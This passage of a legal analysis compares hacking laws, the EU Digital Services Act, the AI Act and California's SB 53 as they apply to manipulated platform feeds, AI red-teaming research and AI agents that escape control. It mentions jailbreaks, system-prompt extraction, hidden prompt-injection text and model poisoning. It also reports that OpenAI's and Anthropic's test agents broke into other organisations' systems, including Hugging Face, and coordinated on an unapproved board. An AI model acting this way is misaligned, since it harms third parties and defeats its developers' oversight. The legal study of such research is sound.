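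X could also ask the French courts to refer article 323-2 to the Constitutional Council, which requires Parliament to define crimes clearly. In 2012 the Council struck down the offence of sexual harassment for vagueness, with immediate effect, which ended pending prosecutions. The Council seems unlikely to strike down an offence that judges have applied to ordinary attacks since 1988. It could instead uphold the article on condition that judges do not apply it to a company's open changes to its own software.

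American judges can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that leaves prosecutors free to choose whom to pursue. Lori Drew helped create a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy to talk to a 13-year-old neighbour, who later killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours under the CFAA for breaking MySpace's terms of service. In 2009 a federal judge set the verdict aside, holding that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague if deliberately breaching a website's terms were enough for a conviction.

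The word "damage" is harder to challenge as vague, because the Act defines it and requires intent to cause it. The Fifth Circuit rejected Michael Thomas's argument that the damage offence was too vague to apply to him after he deleted backups over a weekend. A defendant whose conduct the law plainly covers can't argue that it is unclear for other people. A stranger who hides text telling an AI assistant to delete files therefore can't rely on doubts about whether the law covers an artist who uses Nightshade, though the artist could raise those doubts in her own defence.

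Judges prefer narrowing a vague law to striking it down. In 2010 the Supreme Court limited the offence of fraudulently depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. The Ninth Circuit similarly used strict construction, which means reading criminal laws narrowly, when it decided who had entered Amazon's website. However, a court narrows a law only after somebody has been accused of breaking it.

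### Is a ranking speech?

American officials refused to help the Paris investigators, and a serious constitutional argument supports them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not interfere with those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. On that reasoning, an American prosecutor could not act on Éric Bothorel's complaint that X shows too narrow a range of voices.

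The ruling leaves much open. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the two laws covered. Three justices said that Kagan's discussion of particular feeds was not binding. Kagan set aside "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", and Justice Barrett doubted whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves the choice to an AI tool. X's feed partly works this way, because a model predicts what each user will do. X could much more easily defend an order to boost one politician as expression, but such an order is also what French prosecutors would most like to prove.

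A platform that claims its rankings as speech must also take responsibility for them. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on a lawsuit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". Relying on *Moody*, the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so the law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts did not block the suit. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud, so Musk could have a constitutional right to promote a candidate on X and still be liable for lying to advertisers about it.

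French judges instead apply article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' speech but lets states restrict expression if the restriction is set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect other people's rights. States also have more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political debate. The European reply to the American objection is that a ranking system is a commercial product, so regulating how it holds people's attention or what the company tells customers about it does not censor any post.

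That reply works better for TikTok than for X. A rule against designs that keep children scrolling applies whatever the videos contain. A complaint that X's feed leans to the right is about the opinions in it, and Article 10 protects political opinion most strongly. Article 10 also requires restrictions to be foreseeable and proportionate. French judges would therefore have to explain how X could have foreseen from the verb "fausser" that the law covered its political choices, and why a possible ten-year sentence is proportionate.

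### The people who lie to computers for a living

Research on deployed AI systems often involves deceiving them, which created a legal problem for Xiao and colleagues when they planned to test commercial age-verification systems by having participants wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. They worked with a legal clinic and took care never to enter a system without authorisation. But they would still have had to give the systems false data, and altering government identity documents can itself be a crime. The lawyers were more worried about fraud law than the CFAA.

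Xiao and colleagues found the same difficulty in many kinds of computer science research:

- One team posed as an advertiser on Facebook and ran advertisements for real jobs, to find out whether the platform's delivery system discriminated.
- Another created eight fake Twitter accounts and watched how the variety of sources in their feeds changed.
- A third ran 102 fake Facebook accounts that connected with more than 8,000 real users, who did not know they were part of an experiment.
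- Others sent emails from forged addresses to test providers' defences, or poisoned models that complete programmers' code to see whether the models would write hidden flaws.
- Researchers testing language models disguise harmful requests or pretend to be somebody else, as in the "grandma" jailbreak, in which the user invents a fond memory of a grandmother to obtain forbidden instructions.

Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, but the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a company's confidential business information can be property. A researcher who lies to a chatbot and obtains its system prompt may therefore have taken property, even if she earned nothing and only wanted to publish a paper. She could cite *Desnick v. ABC*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over an undercover television report because the only scheme was to expose bad practices. But that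 was a civil case about journalists, and courts have not treated undercover reporters consistently.

The Washington court that held that researchers could open fake profiles on job sites had already recognised, in 2018, that they had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to use no more deception than a study needs and to pay the normal price for paid services. They also suggest a sandbox that shows the researcher only whether the real system would have let her in. The advice is sensible, but a sandbox limits what she can learn because it does not show how a live product treats its customers.

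Legal uncertainty is harder on academics than on companies. Xiao and colleagues point out that AI companies built their systems on scraped data and are now arguing in court about whether that was lawful. A university may tell a researcher to stop to avoid becoming the test case, a funder may withdraw, and a student on a visa may fear losing it.

Ordinary users face the least risk in the United States. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the law, which Justice Barrett wrote would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Britain gives users less protection, because someone who keeps asking a bank's chatbot for its instructions after it refuses may commit the access offence even if they obtain nothing. There appears to be no public record of either country prosecuting a user merely for jailbreaking a chatbot.

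### How much research has the law stopped?

Some people who exposed security flaws have been fined or threatened with prosecution. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in readable form in its software. He had been investigating a fault for a customer and had helped to make the security hole public. An appeal court upheld the fine. In 2021 the governor of Missouri called for the prosecution of a journalist who had reported that a state website exposed teachers' social security numbers, but prosecutors brought no charges.

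X has used the CFAA against researchers. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly over how the group had collected data. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X aimed to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. Such a suit can discourage other researchers even if it fails, because they may not be able to afford a legal defense.

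The surveys are weaker evidence. In 2020 the CyberUp Campaign, a British group that wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. But the group had an interest in that result, and professionals who worry may still do the work. The group also told Parliament that two thirds of respondents to a government consultation thought the Act protected legitimate security work too little, though people who respond to a consultation about a law tend to be those it bothers.

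Evidence on whether these laws deter researchers is mixed. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, industry bodies say that some British firms route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. This is a real effect on where research happens, but the research still takes place, and nobody has published figures. Xiao and colleagues report that many academics don't consider legal risk at all. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 2,000 papers on attacking machine learning published since 2014, a period when several American appeals courts read the CFAA broadly. Some researchers clearly have reason to be afraid, but nobody knows how many studies they have abandoned.

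### Promises not to prosecute

The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. A researcher who shows that hidden text in an email makes an assistant leak files fits this description well. The policy may not cover a researcher who shows that a lender's chatbot advises women to borrow less than men, because bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense. A model that explains how to make a poison may not have a security flaw in that sense either.

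The policy also helps auditors, because under it, opening fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough for a federal charge. But it binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors and companies that want to sue can ignore it. The department can also change it without Congress. The policy covers only the CFAA, so it gives no protection against wire fraud charges.

AI companies can give researchers permission, which helps under almost every hacking law because the research is then authorised. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a whole set of forbidden questions about dangerous weapons. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published standard wording that companies can use to promise to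 treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue over it.

These safe harbours leave gaps. A company can invite attacks on its model but cannot consent on behalf of a customer whose private messages the model reveals. Xiao and colleagues warn that reward programmes often require secrecy or long delays before publication, and that researchers who break these conditions may lose their permission. A company also has little reason to offer a safe harbour for tests it fears would embarrass it.

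In France, the "legitimate reason" exception in article 323-3-1 covers holding or supplying hacking tools, but not entering a system under article 323-1. A researcher could therefore lawfully own a program that extracts system prompts but commit an offence by running it on someone else's chatbot. Since 2016, France's cybersecurity agency has been able to withhold the name of anyone who reports a flaw in good faith and need not refer the case to prosecutors, but the system's operator can still file a complaint.

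### Portugal, Britain and Germany

Portugal has gone furthest in limiting its cybercrime law. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) describes a new article 8.º-A, which exempts unauthorised access and the interception of data from punishment if the person acts solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security. The decree took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Researchers must immediately report what they find to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. They must also keep any data confidential and delete them within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed.

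The Portuguese exemption excludes social engineering, which normally means tricking people into giving up information or access. A prosecutor could argue that a researcher does the same to a machine when she tells a chatbot she is its administrator. A judge who reads criminal law in the accused's favour should limit the exclusion to deceiving people. The researcher will find it harder to persuade the judge that a biased answer is a vulnerability.

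Britain has promised a defence but not yet enacted one. In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government said it would amend the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning systems connected to the internet, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. It would apply only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

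The proposed defence fits AI testing particularly badly. Asking a chatbot questions is not scanning, and a tester who must stop at the first sign of a flaw can't find out how often a model obeys a hidden instruction. Accredited researchers would have to run the tests personally, and the government has not addressed whether they could use AI agents. Officials fear that criminals would exploit a wider defence. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

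In February 2026 opposition MPs proposed a compulsory review of the need for a defence, according to the debate in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). Peers raised the issue again during the second reading of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*.

The same reform would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspect does before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Breaking an order could mean prison. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that police expect the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Senior officers argued for them after a court jailed two young men for an attack that cost London's transport authority £39 million. A narrow defence would matter more once police had these orders,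 because a researcher could face restrictions without getting the chance to argue the defence at trial.

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for obtaining specially protected data without authority by overcoming the protection. Germany's justice ministry drafted a bill to separate security research from punishable hacking and to raise the penalties for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024). Under the bill, a researcher would have acted with authority if she intended to find and report a security flaw and her access was necessary to find it. The draft left the offence of preparing an attack unchanged. According to heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, this was deliberate, because the new exemption was supposed to protect researchers from that offence too. The article still recommends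 a clarification, because misunderstandings of the offence were already spreading among security researchers.

Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised "legal certainty for IT security research" but has not delivered it, even though the head of the country's cybersecurity agency has called for reform, according to heise's *Hacker Paragraph*. In June 2026 the technology association Bitkom was still urging the government, in its lobbying entry *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), to revive the bill. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computer science society, complained in August that EU law now requires companies to report vulnerabilities while German criminal law deters outsiders from doing so.

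The German draft would have helped a tester who told a bank she had found its chatbot disclosing other customers' balances. A tester who found that the chatbot steered women towards smaller loans would not have been helped by the draft, but she would hardly need it, because she would have asked ordinary questions and read the answers without overcoming any protection.

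## Would platform and AI laws do the job better?

A platform that secretly biases its own feed is hard to convict under a hacking law, mainly because it needs nobody's permission to change its own software. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, avoids this problem by putting duties on the platform itself. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts similar duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Neither law does much about outsiders who manipulate a feed or employees who rewrite a prompt. Regulators have moved slowly and have not yet ruled on political bias in a feed or on an escaped AI agent.

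### One boost, three versions

Suppose again that a platform's software multiplies one politician's scores by ten. The owner may have ordered this in secret, an engineer may have done it without the company's knowledge, or the company may have announced it.

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommendation algorithms. These include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The owner's secret order probably breaches this article. A regulator only has to compare the published terms with the software, without deciding what the feed should have shown. The platform could argue that a rule about one account is not a "main" parameter, but this argument gets weaker as more people see the boosted posts.

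If the company announces the boost, it complies with article 27. But platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year under article 34, and reduce them under article 35. The listed risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the assessment must cover the design of the recommendation algorithm. A platform that openly pushed one candidate to everyone the week before a vote would therefore still have to account for the risk to the election.

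The engineer who acted alone has no duties under the DSA, but his employer might be liable if it was negligent about who could change the ranking. This is odd because under a hacking law he is the easiest of the three to prosecute and his employer is the victim.

These articles do not define a fair feed either. Article 35 requires mitigation that is "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and people will disagree about what that means for political posts. But the Commission can argue about it with the platform over several years and ask for changes before it punishes anybody, whereas a French criminal court can only judge what X has already done.

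The DSA also gives regulators better access to evidence. Under article 40, they can require a large platform to hand over data and explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. In January 2025 the Commission demanded X's internal documents on its recommendation algorithm, amid suspicions that X was manipulating it to shape public debate, according to Agence Europe's *After Elon Musk’s actions, Commission announces it is stepping up its investigation*. It also ordered X to keep records of changes to the algorithm and asked for technical access to the platform (Euronews, 2025). The Commission acted five days after the first reports reached Paris prosecutors and six months before French investigators sent X their own request. The order to keep records could not recover anything X had already deleted, so it may not provide evidence about the summer of 2024.

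### What X has been fined for

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The reasons are in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

- X must pay €45 million for deceiving users with its blue checkmark, which it sold to subscribers after Twitter had used it for accounts whose identity it had checked.
- X must pay €35 million for its archive of advertisements, which people could not search properly.
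- X must pay €40 million for obstructing researchers who were entitled to public data under article 40(12).

None of these is about how X ranks political posts. The checkmark comes closest, because the Commission considered algorithmic amplification as part of what users thought the mark meant. The Commission judged the checkmark partly by what it had meant under Twitter. Earlier behaviour works as a baseline for a badge that meant the same thing for years, but not for a ranking system that changes every day or two.

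The Commission only had to show that X acted intentionally or negligently. X argued that nobody had given it clear guidance. That objection might have mattered a great deal in a criminal court, but the Commission accepted the law's novelty only as a reason for a smaller fine, not as a defence.

It also held Musk personally liable for the whole sum, jointly with three of his companies. It reasoned that a "provider" is the whole economic unit that runs a service, and that Musk controls it. Its evidence of his control included his own posts announcing changes to the checkmark and to researchers' access. In Paris, by contrast, prosecutors must prove what Musk did and what he intended.

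X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, saying that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it has a sovereign right to protect its citizens.

X has agreed to screen researchers' applications faster, give them free data and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping public posts, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. X has until January 2027 to carry it out. If it does, researchers should be able to measure the reach of posts without recruiting volunteers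 to install a browser extension, although public data will not show them the weights.

The fine settled three of the four cases that the Commission opened against X in December 2023, but the question about ranking is still open. On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommendation algorithm and opened a separate one into Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extended investigation covers X's switch to ranking based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. After three years there appears to be no published decision on political bias in ranking, against X or any other platform.

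Politics may explain part of the delay. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published just before the fine, blames the law's complexity, trade talks with Washington and the war in Ukraine. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that regulators can handle more contested kinds of harm if they fail over sexual images of children, the subject of the Grok case. That seems right, because many people would defend X's right to its politics but almost nobody defends the images.

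### TikTok and viewing time

The Commission has been bolder about TikTok. In a preliminary finding of 6 November 2026, it said that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the For You feed shows, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had noticed some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thinks the company neither analysed them properly nor did enough about them.

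Unlike the Paris prosecutors, the Commission does not have to show that TikTok altered its system, because a feed that has always worked as designed can still breach articles 34 and 35.

The remedy is different too. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. A criminal court can punish the people who chose the old weighting but is badly placed to supervise a new one. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

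### The AI Act and manipulated models

Three articles of the AI Act are relevant here, and they apply from different dates.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and has applied since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if the resulting decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recommendation algorithm can be an AI system, so the ban might cover a feed built to push vulnerable teenagers towards self-harm. It would be harder to apply to a politically biased feed, because a regulator would have to show that the bias changed people's decisions and that those decisions caused or were likely to cause significant harm. The small shift in opinion that researchers measured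 on X in 2023 is unlikely to be enough.

A newer ban, on AI tools that undress people in photographs, deals directly with what Grok did. It took effect in the first week of December 2026.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, to protect them against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidential information. It does not punish the attacker. If a man fills his website with poisoned examples and a lender's credit model learns from them, the lender or its supplier may be in breach of the Act, although he has not broken any of its rules. Article 15 was to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Even then, it will not apply directly to the car that misread a stop sign with stickers on it, because the EU regulates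 vehicles under separate safety laws.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since August 2025 their developers have had to test them against attack, secure them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

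### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission's first use of those powers concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, judged the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

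On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. One may be the German website DseWiki, which appears in California's complaint against OpenAI.

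The companies' best defence is article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) and other outlets that the exemption covers such testing. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without a regulator approving each experiment.

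The Commission has two good answers. First, Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model is sold, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside a stranger's servers is acting in the real world, although the companies will say that they never meant to test it there. Second, Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, which would make little sense if everything before the sale were exempt. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would not apply if a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe.

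A second problem is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it. OpenAI could object to a penalty that did not exist at the time. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on what OpenAI did after 2 August, for example whether it kept running similar tests behind weak barriers.

These obstacles are smaller than those a prosecutor faces under a hacking law. Officials can fine a developer for negligently failing to assess the risk, even if they cannot prove that any employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

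### Fifteen days, or seventy-two hours

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million in either state.

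The July break-in shows how narrow the Californian duty is. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining test is whether the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that coordinated on an unapproved message board might meet that test, depending on what they concealed.

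So a developer may not have to tell California when its agents break into another company, which would clearly be a crime if a person did it. That may be one reason the attorney general sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act fits the July attack better. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

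### Five points of comparison

The table compares the laws as they would apply to a platform or AI developer.

| | Hacking laws | DSA | AI Act, article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Any person or company, but rarely a system's own holder | The platform and whoever controls it | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| What officials must prove | A human being's intent or knowledge, to the criminal standard | A breach of duty, at least negligent | A breach of duty, at least negligent | A failure to publish, report or follow its own safety framework |
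| Investigative powers | Searches, seizures, arrest, special techniques | Demands for information, interviews, inspections, orders to keep records | Demands for information, evaluation of the model | Ordinary civil litigation |
| Maximum penalty | Prison; in France ten years, or €1.5 million for a company, if an organised group offends | 6% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation |
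| Reach across borders | Suspects and evidence abroad need another state's help | Any platform serving users in the EU | Any model on the EU market | Developers the state's courts can reach |

The last row slightly overstates the regulators' power. The Commission can address a decision to a company in Texas, but only courts inside the EU have to enforce it. The Commission has leverage over X because X does business in Europe, and if X gave up that business, it could ignore the fine. The Paris judges have less leverage because the US government has refused to help them.

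### Why keep the criminal offences?

Platform and AI laws do not cover most of the people in these cases. Druking, the Korean blogger who inflated votes on comments, would have had no duties under the DSA. Neither would a stranger who hides an instruction in an email, or the employee who xAI says rewrote Grok's prompt. Regulators reach such people only indirectly, by making companies guard against them. In December 2026, for example, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The finding may protect Facebook's users, but it is not a substitute for prosecuting the scammers.

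Criminal investigators also have powers that regulators lack. X answered at least six of the Commission's requests for information, yet withheld the turnover of Musk's wider group, which the Commission needed to calculate the maximum fine. The Commission may inspect a company's premises, but if the company resists, national police usually step in. Investigating judges can order a search from the start and question individual engineers as suspects. An engineer facing ten years in prison has a stronger reason to explain who ordered a change than one whose employer faces a fine.

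Two other arguments for using criminal law are less common. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply only to platforms with at least 45 million users, so a smaller network that secretly manipulated a regional election would face little more than the disclosure rule. Judges, who have no role in trade talks, are also more independent than the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States while it investigates American companies. The Commission says that its DSA cases and the trade talks do not affect each other.

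Criminal law, however, is poorly suited to questions of degree, because a court can only convict or acquit. Prosecutors must show beyond serious doubt that a particular person did something the statute already forbade, whereas the trouble with TikTok's feed is a pattern that perhaps nobody intended. Criminal penalties for companies are also light. The maximum French fine for X is about one eightieth of what the European Commission has already fined it, so the threat of prosecution deters almost only individuals, most of whom live outside France.

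X could also argue that the DSA displaces the French charge. The DSA sets common rules for the whole EU, and article 56 gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the duties in articles 34 and 35 against the largest platforms. A French prosecution that in substance punishes X for failing to manage political risk would be enforcing those duties. France may still apply national laws that pursue different aims, and prosecutors would say that article 323-2 protects the integrity of computer systems. That answer works if they are prosecuting a concealed change, but much less well if they are prosecuting a lack of pluralism.

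A future fine over X's ranking might block the Paris case, because the EU bars punishing anyone twice for the same facts. The Court of Justice does allow two sets of proceedings if they pursue complementary aims and the authorities coordinate to keep the total punishment proportionate. The December fine does not block the Paris case because it concerns different conduct.

### Proposals for new offences

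Legislators have mostly regulated algorithms or made existing crimes more serious when someone uses AI. No French law appears to make manipulating an algorithm a crime in itself. A 2018 electoral law requires platforms to disclose who pays to promote political content in the months before a national vote, with up to a year in prison for breaches, but it does not cover a ranking that nobody paid for. The parliamentary committee whose report led to the criminal inquiry into TikTok proposed a new offence of "digital negligence", but it was aimed at parents.

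In the United States, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced in the Senate the same month, would let people sue large platforms whose recommendation algorithms foreseeably cause injury or death. Neither bill would make it a crime to skew what a feed shows, and after *Moody* a law that did so would probably violate the First Amendment.

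China comes closest to banning algorithmic manipulation directly. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid providers to use them to manipulate rankings or search results or to control lists of trending topics. The fine is at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The same rules require providers to promote "mainstream values", so the state defines what counts as an undistorted feed. That solves the problem of proving distortion, but most democracies would find a state-defined standard worse than the difficulty of proof.

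Italy's proposal is more relevant to escaping agents. A law of September 2025 required the government to draft offences for failing to take adequate safety measures when producing or professionally using AI, where this creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security. The offences would cover carelessness as well as intent. They would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless it created such a danger, but they might cover a similar intrusion into a hospital.

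The newest international text changes little. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and will enter into force once 40 states have ratified it. Its articles do not mention artificial intelligence. They require states to criminalise much the same conduct as the Budapest Convention and define a computer system about as broadly. They allow states to recognise the work of security researchers but do not require it.

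Its fraud article, article 13, covers deceiving a person but also entering data so that another person loses property. If a stranger posted a review with hidden text that made a shopping agent pay him, a court applying the article would not have to decide whether the agent was deceived. It would still have to decide whether he acted without right, since the page invites reviews.
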